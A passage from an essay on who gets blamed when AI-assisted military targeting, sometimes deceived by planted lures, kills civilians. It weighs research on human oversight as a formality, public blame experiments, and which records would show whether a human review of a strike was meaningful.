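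Elish also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, but the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that operators are most at risk of blame straight after a highly publicised accident. A side that sets a lure wants immediate publicity, so the officer who approved the strike may face blame before anyone has examined the software or the planted cue.

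Elish's cases illustrate a pattern but don't show how common it is, and armies don't always blame their operators. The American inquiry into Azizabad cleared the troops. After an American aircraft killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, the military disciplined 16 service members but found no war crime, according to *Mistakes in War* (2024). That outcome is closer to Elish's pattern, although some of the 16 may well have deserved discipline. The published version of *Mistakes in War* mainly argues that repeated errors in American counterterrorism strikes were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from them.

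### Oversight that people can't provide

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues more broadly that human review can shield institutions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, mostly about civilian matters such as policing and sentencing. He found that they rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, though most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a poor system and to blame frontline staff when it fails.

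Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said the software hadn't failed, though he had admitted it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. They had done poor work, but other people had decided to give them such an unreliable tool.

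Green says this lets agencies and vendors "have it both ways", promoting an algorithm as better than human judgment and then defending it from criticism by pointing to the human who checks it. Armies can do the same by praising targeting software for its speed and then answering doubts by saying an officer always decides. An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft makes this charge about Israel's Lavender, calling the reviewers' role "laundering algorithmic decisions with a veneer of authorization". That description fits the reported checks of about 20 seconds better than the ones that took hours.

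Green's evidence on what human reviewers can do comes mainly from civilian work before 2021, and later tests on soldiers were more encouraging. But his argument about legitimacy doesn't depend entirely on reviewers performing badly, since he points out that even good oversight would make it harder to ask whether an agency should use the system at all. That objection is weaker for lured strikes, because if reviewers really did catch most lures, an army would have earned some of the trust it was claiming.

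### Why a name still matters

An obvious reply to Elish and Green is that removing the officer would make things worse, because nobody can try a computer in court. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the moral burden must stay with "the humans who decide when and how force is used". An audit trail of their decisions would then give investigators evidence against them. Filler also thinks a commander can be at fault for refusing AI where it could reasonably have reduced civilian harm.

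Keeping a person responsible may also make people more careful. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* raises the worry that soldiers who can blame their software for mistakes have less reason to prevent them. This is nearly the reverse of Elish's worry.

These views are compatible if the person recorded as responsible has real control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. This would at least move the blame up from the operator. But it could become another formality if the volunteer faces no penalty, and it seems unfair to imprison someone for an event nobody could have foreseen.

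A better arrangement would also name whoever chose the software, whoever set the confidence level required to propose a target, and whoever decided how long reviewers would get. An officer who approves a strike after three minutes is responsible for how he used them, and the commander who allowed only three minutes should answer for that limit.

### How the public assigns blame

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) tested whether people blame humans and machines differently for the same military decision. In the study, 720 people recruited online read a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are about to carry out a suicide bombing, but the strike would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then launches the strike or cancels it.

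After adjusting for overall differences, Malle and colleagues found that the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, on a 100-point scale, while the machines received 7.2 points less. They found a similar pattern in a second study of 549 people. They think people partly excused the pilot for launching because he was following an approved plan. When they gave the pilot full authority to decide in a third study, the extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, though this change was not quite statistically significant.

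If that explanation is right, approval from above protects the person who fires more than it protects the officer with the final say. But the effects were small, and in the first study the researchers had to exclude 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone, because they didn't accept that a machine could make moral decisions. The terrorists in the story were also real, whereas a lured strike may bring no military gain to set against the deaths.

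*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less as the machine became more autonomous. Keeping a person in control therefore seems to keep blame on that person, which is useful to an adversary who wants a culprit. The result doesn't show whether the army as a whole gets more or less blame.

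Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether the other was a human or a machine. If this also holds when one agent is a deceiver, convincing proof of a lure should reduce the blame on the officer who fell for it.

Two studies from outside war suggest why an approving officer is easy to blame. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, and the person independently decided to hack banks. Participants blamed the person more than the AI, and blamed the AI more when the roles were reversed. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), some participants justified their judgments by saying that a human should have been reviewing the AI's decisions. An army that has a reviewer can answer that complaint, but then has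 to explain why the reviewer missed the error.

The public also cares about intent. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon* describes six survey experiments by a researcher named Roblin, in which support for using force was lower when civilian deaths seemed foreseeable than when they seemed accidental. Proof that the army was tricked would help it by making the deaths look accidental. Evidence that the army knew about earlier traps would make the deaths look foreseeable, and the officer's approval would then look worse.

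None of these studies tested a lured strike, or compared one that a person had approved with one that nobody had. But they suggest that human approval mostly shifts blame onto people and only sometimes reduces it. Approval probably helps the attacking army most with its own public, since people on the victims' side may blame the army whatever procedure it followed.

### Telling a sound review from a formality

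A signature approving a strike doesn't show how carefully the reviewer checked the target. To judge that, outsiders need records made before the strike, because an army that has just killed civilians has a strong incentive to describe its checks as thorough.

| Record | Sign of a sound review | Sign of a formality |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Recent evidence from separate sources, each labelled with its origin | Only the software's summary |
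| Time spent | Long enough to open the evidence, or a stated emergency | A few seconds when the strike could have waited |
| Warnings about lures | The reviewer had them and looked for civilians | They never left the intelligence office |
| Earlier refusals | Some, with reasons that later evidence supports | None, or refusals without reasons |

No single piece of evidence is enough to show whether human review was meaningful. Green notes that some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping, but people often override algorithms wrongly, so a high refusal rate alone is weak evidence of careful review.

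An army should create some records before it uses the software. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification for public approval. An army couldn't publish everything, since a list of its software's weaknesses would help anyone planning a lure. It could show the full document to legislators or inspectors with security clearance and publish a version without those weaknesses. Investigators could later compare the review the army promised with the one that took place.

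After a strike, the attacker could quickly admit that it fired, if it did, and preserve its records without yet blaming an officer, a machine or the enemy. After the Mosul strike, the coalition first blamed the enemy, and after the Minab strike, the Pentagon published no findings for months. In both cases, people had to form a view with very little reliable information from the side that had most of it.

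An independent investigation should examine both sides. *This Is What Happens When the Basic Rules of War Are Ignored*, from JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, accepts the demand for credible and transparent investigations but complains that critics rarely ask how the enemy's tactics contributed to a mistake. The complaint is fair, provided the answer rests on evidence that outsiders can test. Nasu (2025) observes that even flagrant violations are hard to prove during a war. With a lure, investigators must also find out who planted the cue. They would need the attacker's files as well as access to the site and witnesses.

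The most useful document might be a warning, written before the strike, that the enemy was setting lures. It would support the attacker's claim that it was tricked, but also show that the attacker had reason to check more carefully. Some officers might therefore prefer not to write such warnings down. An inquiry could discourage this by treating missing records as a failure in itself, though a criminal court would still need proof against the person on trial.
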